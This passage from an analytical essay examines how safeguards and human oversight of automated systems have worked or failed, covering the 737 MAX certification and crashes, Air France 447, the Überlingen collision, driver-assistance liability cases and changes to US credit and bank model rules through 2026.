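Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did need it. In 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the meeting minutes, if they presented it as new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".

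In March 2016, hours after its managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House Transportation Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated its managers' decision with the request to the FAA.

The FAA might have caught the problem if it had checked MCAS itself. But the law lets it delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, and Boeing had about 1,500 people in the unit that did this work for the FAA. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The office had to supervise Boeing's unit and also decide the matters the FAA had kept for itself, across five aircraft programmes.

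The FAA delegated approval of about 40% of the certification plans at the start of the MAX project and more as the work went on, including the MCAS safety documents it had first kept. JATR found that even the papers the FAA received would not have shown its engineers which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser, because Boeing had spread the description over several documents.

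In 2015 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 an authorised employee raised concerns about repeated activations. Neither the question nor the concerns led to an adequate change, and the FAA did not hear about the 2016 concerns. That year, 39% of the authorised employees who answered an internal Boeing survey reported perceiving "undue pressure".

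### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and on the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the symptoms and told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser. They did so and landed safely in Jakarta. The captain logged several of the warnings but did not mention that the crew had cut the power.

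The crew that took over the next morning did not know about them. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, starting again each time the pilots corrected it. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died, and a diver died during the search.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself, but the order did not name MCAS. In December an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX could have up to 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

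On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times. The pilots cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the FAA had advised, but the stabiliser had already moved a long way and the aircraft was going too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

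Some commentators blamed the airlines and their pilots. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on 737s. But both captains and the Lion Air first officer each had over 4,000 hours on the type. The flight the night before the first crash is better evidence of whether the pilots were to blame, because its two pilots faced the same fault and needed help from a third who had no flying duties.

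### The reviews and the 2020 reform

The official reviews agreed that MCAS should not have depended on one sensor, but they disagreed about the system that approved it. The House report, written by Democratic staff, blamed Boeing's cost-cutting and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary found in January 2020 that certification, including delegation, was effective and had contributed to a very good safety record. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations. If that is true, a manufacturer could follow the rules and still build this aircraft.

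The FAA's review summary (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser among the safety issues the agency had to resolve. The corrected software compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by too much. It activates only once for each genuine event, and never so strongly that a pilot can't counter it by pulling on the control column. Pilots must also train in a simulator. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020.

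Congress reformed certification the following month. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) describes an earlier version of the bill that became the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA, rather than the manufacturer, approves each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face fines. Before delegating approval of a new safety-critical feature, the agency must review the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The Act also directed the FAA to have manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times, which is partly why the agency rewrote its main safety guidance in 2024.

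Congress soon relaxed one part of the reform. The 737 is Boeing's only airliner family without a modern alerting system that ranks warnings by urgency. The FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that adding one to the MAX would cost too much. The Act barred the agency from certifying any more airliners without such a system after December 2022. Two more MAX versions were not ready by then, so Congress dropped the deadline for them. In return, it required every MAX to get an extra source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings within three years of the largest version's approval. The FAA certified that version, the MAX 10, in October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that this triggered the new requirements.

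### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that set training requirements. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing promised to reform and to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. The total included a $244 million fine and a $500 million fund for the victims' families. One of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, was the only person to stand trial, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

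The agreement was two days from expiring when a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. Prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken its promise to run an effective compliance programme, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December because of how it provided for choosing an independent monitor. In May 2025 the Justice Department offered Boeing an agreement with no conviction, worth about $1.1 billion, including more money for the families and for safety work. Many families objected. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, writing that he did not think the outcome served the public interest but had no power to prevent it.

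Nobody went to prison, and Boeing has not been convicted. Prosecutors charged the company over the deception but not over its decision to rely on a single sensor.

### Does the work have to go to the maker?

Defenders of delegation can point out that an aircraft's designers understand it best. This applies Jensen and Meckling's argument that knowledge and authority belong in the same place. A government agency would struggle to hire and keep 1,500 specialists for one manufacturer, and they would know less than the engineers they were checking. JATR said that delegation is common practice among most of the world's regulators, and that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if oversight is adequate.

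But a lack of deep expertise had little to do with the FAA's failure with MCAS. An FAA engineer would have needed to know only that one sensor could trigger MCAS, that its limit had risen fourfold and that a test pilot had taken over ten seconds to respond. JATR believed the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying it. The agency can reasonably leave calculations and tests to the manufacturer while keeping control of the severity ratings and the assumptions about pilots, and the 2020 Act moves in that direction.

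Hiring more engineers would not be enough on its own, because a regulator also needs the independence to act on what its specialists know. The House Transportation Committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example on lightning protection for the 787. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 43% of the safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much, and 49% did not expect anyone to act on safety concerns.

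The FAA has since run something close to an experiment with a simpler kind of delegation. Besides approving designs, it certifies that each finished aircraft matches its design and is safe to fly. It had let Boeing do these checks, but took them back for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, FAA and Boeing inspectors did the checks in alternate weeks and produced similar findings, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. In July 2026 the agency gave the work back to Boeing, and it says its own inspectors can now look for defects earlier in production. It had also raised the limit on MAX production, which it set after the Alaska Airlines accident, from 38 a month to 47.

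The similar findings are reassuring, though Boeing knew throughout that the FAA was comparing them. They also come from inspectors checking finished aircraft against an approved design. Neither the trial nor the handover tested whether Boeing's staff would now tell the FAA that a design is wrong.

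## Does keeping a human in charge work?

Boeing's safety case for MCAS relied on pilots to correct the software within four seconds. Many other systems also depend on a person stepping in when the machine fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often goes wrong.

### What the machine leaves behind

Bainbridge observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks the designers couldn't automate. The operator of an automated plant mostly has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

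Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An operator who once ran a plant by hand but has spent years monitoring it may overcorrect and make it oscillate. He then can't tell whether the strange readings come from the fault or from his own corrections. He also doesn't know what the plant has been doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in seconds can't do this, and needs more skill than usual because something is already wrong.

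Watching the computer is no easier. Experiments on vigilance have found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for judging which of its decisions are wrong.

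The loss of skill caused by automation can take a generation to appear. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were running well because the people watching them had once controlled them by hand, and that their successors would never have learned how.

Bainbridge favoured automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, she thought only an automatic response would work, and that if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. For slower failures, she suggested that operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

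### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. At about 02:00 UTC, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge of the Airbus A330. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the rest of the flight from the plane's recorders.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the airspeed readings no longer agreed, probably after ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The younger copilot, who was flying, pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed. Eleven seconds later his colleague called out that they had lost the speeds, and then asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing, and by then it had lost a good deal of speed.

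At 2:10:51 the stall warning began, and it sounded for 54 seconds. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The copilot increased the thrust and pulled up again. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The recordings stop at 2:14:28, and nobody survived.

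The original fault was minor, and no speed display was wrong for more than about a minute. The BEA found that the copilots had never practised flying by hand or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Neither copilot called for that procedure or mentioned the stall warning.

The stall warning's design made things worse. The computers reject readings of the wings' angle when the measured speed falls below 60 knots, and the warning depends on those readings. The warning therefore stopped when the stall was very deep and came back when the copilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

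Regulators had classified the loss of airspeed readings as a "major" failure, and Boeing later gave the same rating to an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight. Both classifications relied on pilots keeping control and quickly working out what was wrong. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings and landed safely, but the BEA found that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure and that nobody had acted on this.

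### Which skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a NASA experiment that put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automatic systems in stages. Only two of the pilots said they at least sometimes practised with all the flight automation off, yet the group still handled the controls fairly well.

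The pilots had much more trouble with the mental work of flying. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude. The researchers also blocked the airspeed sensors, roughly the failure the Air France crew faced, and switched off the automatic alerts. Fifteen of the 16 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half set it off four or more times. Unlike the Air France copilot, 14 of them responded to the first warning by lowering the nose.

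The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more set off more stall warnings. This fits the idea that people keep their skills if they closely follow what the machine is doing, but it could also mean that less attentive pilots are worse at everything. The study had no comparison group of pilots who had used less automation, so we can't tell how many of these errors automation caused.

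Evidence from medicine weakly supports the same conclusion. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using such software in late 2021. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, gives the uncertainty range for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 points.

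Six points is a large drop for three months, and AI may not explain all of it. The number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, discusses a study by Okumura and colleagues which found that doctors instead learned from the software over time. Both results could be right if some doctors study what the software marks and others wait for it to mark something.

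### Accepting the machine's answer

Even a reviewer whose skills are current may not use them. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. They found it in both experts and beginners and concluded that training or instructions could not reliably prevent it. Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled studies of software that advises doctors and similar users in 2012. People given wrong advice were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than those given none.

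Reviewers can also overrule software that is right. Suppose a program gets 90 cases out of 100 right, and a reviewer working alone would get 80. The reviewer overrules the program 12 times, correcting four of its mistakes but making eight of its correct answers wrong. Together they get 86 right, more than the reviewer alone but fewer than the program alone.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. Combinations also did better where people alone were more accurate than the AI, presumably because they could tell when to trust it.

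The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then, which makes it harder for a reviewer to add anything on ordinary cases. But the experiments measured average performance, and lawmakers usually want a human reviewer to prevent rare disasters. A reviewer who changes eight correct answers to wrong ones may still be worth having if one of the four mistakes she catches would have killed someone.

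Many laws assume that human oversight works. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's seller can blame the official who approved the result. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the plan.

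Few agencies could meet this demanding standard, and some would go back to unaided officials, who also make plenty of mistakes. It is still a better test than British law's "meaningful human involvement", because a reviewer can have time, training and discretion and still not improve the decisions.

### When people stepped in

Eight months before the Air France crash, the pilots of another Airbus A330 had to step in when its automation failed. Qantas flight 72 was cruising from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when one of its three data units began sending false readings. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that a weakness in the flight control software, which testing had missed, let these readings trigger a dive. The captain pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft took about two seconds to respond. The dive threw people against the ceiling and injured at least 110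 of the 303 passengers. A second, gentler dive followed less than three minutes later.

The captain had already noticed that his speed and altitude displays were fluctuating while the other two sets were steady, so he was flying by the steady ones. He kept the autopilot and automatic thrust off for the rest of the flight. The crew couldn't silence the false warnings, and the screen that normally lists faults and remedies didn't help. They landed at Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, about 50 minutes after the first dive.

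The captain probably did not prevent a crash, since the ATSB thought it very unlikely that the software's weakness could have caused anything worse. But he safely landed an unreliable aircraft with a damaged cabin, which the computers could not have done that day. He also had advantages over the Air France copilots. The weather was clear, two sets of instruments agreed, and he was an experienced captain already in his seat when the trouble started.

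Having good reasons to doubt a machine also mattered in a Soviet bunker on 26 September 1983. Satellite data indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had only minutes to judge the warning, and he reported a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov later said he had been far from certain.

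### Whom should a pilot obey?

Keeping a human in charge can also cause an accident. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were flying towards each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots aboard, and the other was a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, most of them children on a school trip. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

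BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) describes the last minute before the collision. At 21:34:49 the air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. Just as he finished, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed. In the Tupolev, a copilot pointed out that the system was calling for a climb, and the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his order and told them to look for traffic on their right, although it was on their left. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people on board.

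The Zurich controller was working two desks alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had shut down the visual collision alert and the main telephone lines, and nobody had told him that the alert was off. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach Zurich by phone. TCAS did not send its instructions to the ground, so the Zurich controller did not know that he was contradicting them.

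Either authority would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it.

| Tupolev follows | Boeing follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Controller: descend | Controller: stay level | They separate |
| TCAS: climb | TCAS: descend | They separate |
| TCAS: climb | Controller: stay level | They separate, but more slowly |
| Controller: descend | TCAS: descend | They collide |

The rules did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. In a 2002 letter, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, pointed out that its 1997 training objectives already said pilots should follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it (ICAO 2002). But the Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller priority. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, both crews were following their own countries' procedures, and neither broke the international standard,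 which let captains use their best judgement.

In October 2002 the BFU recommended requiring pilots to obey TCAS whatever a controller says. ICAO revised its procedures for 2003, and regulators have since written the same priority into their own rules. The UK CAA's version, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the system immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

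Pilots gave up less authority than it seems. ICAO's revised *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Aircraft Operations* still contained the clause about best judgement, and a crew heading for a mountain may refuse to descend. But pilots lost the freedom to follow another person's instruction over the machine's. That makes sense when two parties have to act together within seconds and only the machines have the instructions given to both. A reviewer who approves loans one at a time doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, so Überlingen is a poor argument for making loan officers obey the score.

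### Blame and the nearest human

In February 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children at Überlingen killed the Zurich controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of the air traffic company's employees, including managers, of negligent homicide.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks that when an automated system fails, institutions usually blame the nearest person, whom she calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, although the operator may have had little control over what happened. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447, because much of the public discussion treated the pilots' mistakes as separate from the automation that had shaped them.

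The first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving test car fits her account closely. In March 2018 an Uber car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

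A Florida verdict against Tesla fits less well. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on, which steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead but requires the driver's constant attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. He later said he had trusted the technology too much.

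In August 2025 a Miami jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. This was the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot, according to the defence law firm WSHB. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury blamed the driver most. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general has also filed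 arguments. A state bill that would have limited the liability of companies making such systems died in committee in March.

The driver still took two thirds of the blame, as Elish would expect, but that didn't protect Tesla. If the appeals court strikes out only the punitive damages, the company will still owe about $43 million. The outcome differed from Tempe partly because Vasquez faced a criminal case. Prosecutors need someone whose conduct fits an offence, and a distracted driver's conduct easily does. In a civil case, injured people choose whom to sue, and they have good reason to look for a defendant who can pay.

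### Britain moves the responsibility

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* takes a different approach. A person sitting at the controls while an authorised self-driving feature is on becomes a "user-in-charge", someone who could control the vehicle but is not doing so. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the primary responsibility lies with an authorised company, such as the manufacturer, as the law firm Shakespeare Martineau explains. Insurers pay injured people under an earlier Act, passed in 2018, according to CMS, another law firm.

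The government may authorise a car only if it can drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it, so the Act doesn't require the user to do what Bainbridge thought impossible. She must still take over when the car signals her to, and she loses her protection if she has had enough time and does nothing. A smaller version of the old problem remains, because she will have been reading or watching a film and may have driven very little that year.

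The Act would not have helped McGee. His car needed supervision, so in Britain he would have remained the driver and faced the consequences alone, apart from any claim that the car was defective. The same applies to anyone driving a car that only assists its driver. The Act does make it an offence to market such a car as self-driving, which matters for a product called Autopilot.

None of this has yet been tested on the road. The published text marks the immunity as not in force, and *UK Automated Vehicles Act*, an overview by Carrilho updated in September 2026, still describes full implementation as being in the future. The government has been aiming for the second half of 2027.

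### Time, information, practice and authority

A person can correct a failure only if it develops slowly enough. The Air France crew had 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the first instruction to climb and the collision. When failures develop that fast, somebody has to set the limit at which the machine stops in advance. Slowing the machine down can also give people more time, as it did at Citigroup. In an office, the constraint is usually workload, as it was for the loan officer with eighty files.

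The person in charge also needs information that doesn't come from the machine she is checking. Petrov had ground radar and the Qantas captain had two other sets of instruments, but the pilots of the first 737 MAX to crash didn't know that MCAS existed. Adding warnings is no substitute for this information. Citigroup's trader dismissed every warning he received.

Practice costs money, and regulators have had to require it. After several stall accidents, including a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York, the FAA issued a rule in 2013 requiring airline pilots to train in full stalls in a simulator by 2019. Hospitals have a harder choice, because they have no equally good simulator for colonoscopy. Doctors could keep their skills by doing some examinations without AI, but if the software really finds more adenomas, those patients would be more likely to have one missed.

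The last condition is the authority to stop the machine, or to overrule whoever is following it. The Tupolev's copilot correctly questioned the descent twice. He was sitting behind the two men flying, with no official function on that flight, and the BFU found that he couldn't get anyone to listen. Bank reviewers who have to justify only their disagreements with the score face a milder form of this problem. A bank that wants them to be willing to disagree could also ask for reasons when they agree, at least on a sample of files, and check afterwards whether their decisions were right.

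## Which safeguards are still in force in 2026, and why those?

A right to overrule a machine, or to demand reasons for its decisions, helps only while people still apply it. The table lists 25 of the main safeguards from the four cases. Its verdicts use the 20-year test of durability, so a safeguard still in force but introduced after 2006 is too recent to judge.

| Case | Safeguard | Since | In force, December 2026? | Enforced? | Verdict |
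|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Cap on a company's capital (New York) | 1811 | No, ended 1890 | – | Lapsed |
| Companies | Contracts outside a company's purpose are void (UK) | 1875 | No, eroded from 1972 | – | Lapsed |
| Companies | Company guilty of its staff's crimes (US) | 1909 | Yes | Yes, mostly through settlements | Durable |
| Companies | Tanker owners must prove they can pay for a spill (US) | 1990 | Yes | Yes, as a condition of entry | Durable |
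| Companies | Lower fines for firms with compliance programmes (US) | 1991 | Yes | Only 11 firms had earned the credit by 2022 | Unclear |
| Companies | Directors' duty to watch over the company (Delaware) | 1996 | Yes | Yes, more often since 2019 | Durable |
| Companies | Corporate manslaughter Act (UK) | 2007 | Yes | Yes, mostly against small firms | Too young |
| Credit | Right to see and dispute one's credit file (US) | 1970 | Yes | Yes, largely through private lawsuits | Durable |
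| Credit | Specific reasons for a refusal (US) | 1976 | Yes | Yes, but less by the CFPB | Durable |
| Credit | Scoring models must be statistically sound (US) | 1970s | Yes | Hard to tell | Unclear |
| Credit | Effects test in Regulation B (US) | 1977 | No, ended July 2026 | – | Lapsed |
| Credit | Examiners' guidance on credit scoring (US) | 1997 | No, ended April 2026 | – | Lapsed |
| Credit | Guidance on banks' models, SR 11-7 (US) | 2011 | No, replaced April 2026 | – | Lapsed |
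| Credit | Circular on explaining refusals by algorithm (US) | 2022 | No, ended May 2025 | – | Lapsed |
| Credit | Ban on solely automated decisions (EU) | 2018 | Yes | Yes, slowly | Too young |
| Trading | Market-wide circuit breakers (US) | 1988 | Yes | Yes, last used March 2020 | Durable |
| Trading | Brokers' automatic order checks (US) | 2010 | Yes | Yes | Too young |
| Trading | Price bands on single shares (US) | 2013 | Yes | Yes, automatically | Too young |
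| Trading | Algorithm tests and kill switches (EU) | 2018 | Yes | Yes, unevenly | Too young |
| Flight | Pilot must keep a lookout under autopilot (US) | 1949 | Yes | Yes | Durable |
| Flight | Independent accident investigators (US) | 1975 | Yes | Yes | Durable |
| Flight | Confidential reporting of mistakes (US) | 1976 | Yes | Yes | Durable |
| Flight | Safety assessment with a one-in-a-billion limit (US) | 1982 | Yes, rewritten 2024 | Yes, though it missed MCAS | Durable |
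| Flight | Collision-avoidance system outranks the controller (worldwide) | 2003 | Yes | Yes | Durable |
| Flight | Tighter aircraft certification (US) | 2020 | Yes, with one deadline dropped | Yes | Too young |

Eleven of the 25 safeguards are durable, and five of those come from aviation, where nothing on the list has lapsed. The proportion probably overstates how often safeguards last, because people remember the ones that lasted and forget many that didn't.

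Four of the six lapsed safeguards would once have passed the same test. The rule against contracts outside a company's purpose stood for 97 years before Parliament began to cut it back. New York's cap lasted 79 years, the effects test 49 and the credit-scoring guidance 29. Even a safeguard that has lasted a generation can disappear within months, as American credit rules did in 2025 and 2026.

### Explaining a refusal by algorithm

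American lenders must still tell applicants why they were refused credit. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) concluded that this applied even when a lender's model was too complicated for anyone to explain. Lenders were not allowed to use a model that prevented them from giving accurate reasons, and not understanding their own system was no defence. Some lenders use software that estimates a model's reasons afterwards. The bureau warned that they had to be able to check those estimates, which might be impossible for the most opaque models. A 2023 circular dealt with lenders' use of the regulation's sample refusal forms.

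On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars along with 65 other guidance documents. It gave three reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025). It wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced firms' costs. It was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require, because other federal and state agencies did much of the same work. It also thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on documents that were never binding. The bureau said that much of its past guidance went beyond the law, but it didn't argue that these two circulars did.

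The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that trains lawyers for borrowers, replied that the law itself had not changed. The statute, Regulation B and its official commentary all remain, judges can still adopt the circulars' reasoning, and a new director could restore the circulars as easily as this one withdrew them (NCLC 2025). That seems legally correct, but enforcement is weaker. Although a refused applicant can sue, she has no way of knowing that the reasons in her letter are wrong unless somebody inspects the model.

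Lenders did not clearly benefit either. The lawyers Kolodziej and Chastain (2025) argued in *CFPB's Guidance Withdrawal Deepens Industry Uncertainty* that the withdrawal had left firms less sure of where they stood. The administration also tried to halt the bureau's funding. Berry (2026) reports in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* that a federal judge ruled the attempt unlawful and unconstitutional in September 2026, as two other judges had before.

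### The guidance on banks' models

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on managing models. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, also rescinded its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modelling. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks had complained that the old guidance worked as a more rigid rulebook than intended, especially for small banks.

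| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with over $30 billion |
| Validators | Independent of the builders, with pay that doesn't depend on approval | Rigour matters more than where they sit in the bank |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model's importance and risk |
| Fixed-rule software | Not clearly excluded | Excluded |
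| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| A bank that ignores it | Risked criticism from examiners | Faces no supervisory criticism |

The new guidance still recommends validation, monitoring and effective challenge. Like the 2011 document, it is not formally binding. The 2011 document mattered because examiners criticised banks that fell short, so the new promise not to criticise them probably weakens these safeguards more than the shorter text does. The regulators can still act if poor control of models makes a bank unsafe.

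The narrower definition also leaves out some systems that could cause trouble. The guidance would now cover Freddie Mac's statistical underwriting software but not Fannie Mae's first system, which only automated its manual rules. It would also not cover a bank's order router with the same fault as the one at Knight Capital, which was a broker.

The regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their model risk guidance because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", and they plan to ask for comments on banks' use of them. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that this leaves bankers to work out the risks themselves. Guidance on such a fast-moving technology would date quickly, but the 2011 principles, such as having someone other than the builder check the system, don't depend on which technology a bank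 uses. The OCC has since given its examiners a separate framework for advanced AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026).

### Discrimination without intent

From 1977, Regulation B's "effects test" extended the regulation beyond deliberate discrimination to neutral-looking practices that harmed a protected group more than others without a good enough business reason. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removes the test on 21 July.

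The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases its case against liability for unintended effects mainly on the wording of the Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers such effects, partly because its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to motives. The bureau found no such wording in the credit Act and noted that the Federal Reserve had relied only on congressional committee reports when it adopted the effects test. The bureau also feared that lenders would consider race to avoid being sued, or would avoid trying cheaper methods. A presidential order of April 2025 had already told agencies to drop this kind of liability wherever they could.

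About 64,500 people and organisations commented, most of them against the change, and the bureau adopted it as proposed. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that in 1971 the Supreme Court read similar words in employment law to cover discriminatory effects, and that a Senate committee named that case as a guide when Congress expanded the credit Act in 1976. Regulators under both parties then read the Act the same way for decades, and Congress amended it several times without objecting.

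The bureau's reading of the statute is reasonable, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the effects test applies to credit. The committee report is the critics' best evidence, but judges now give such reports less weight than they did in the 1970s. Since a 2024 ruling, judges interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies, so neither the 1977 reading nor the 2026 one binds them. An applicant can still argue for an effects test in court, but the regulation no longer supports that argument.

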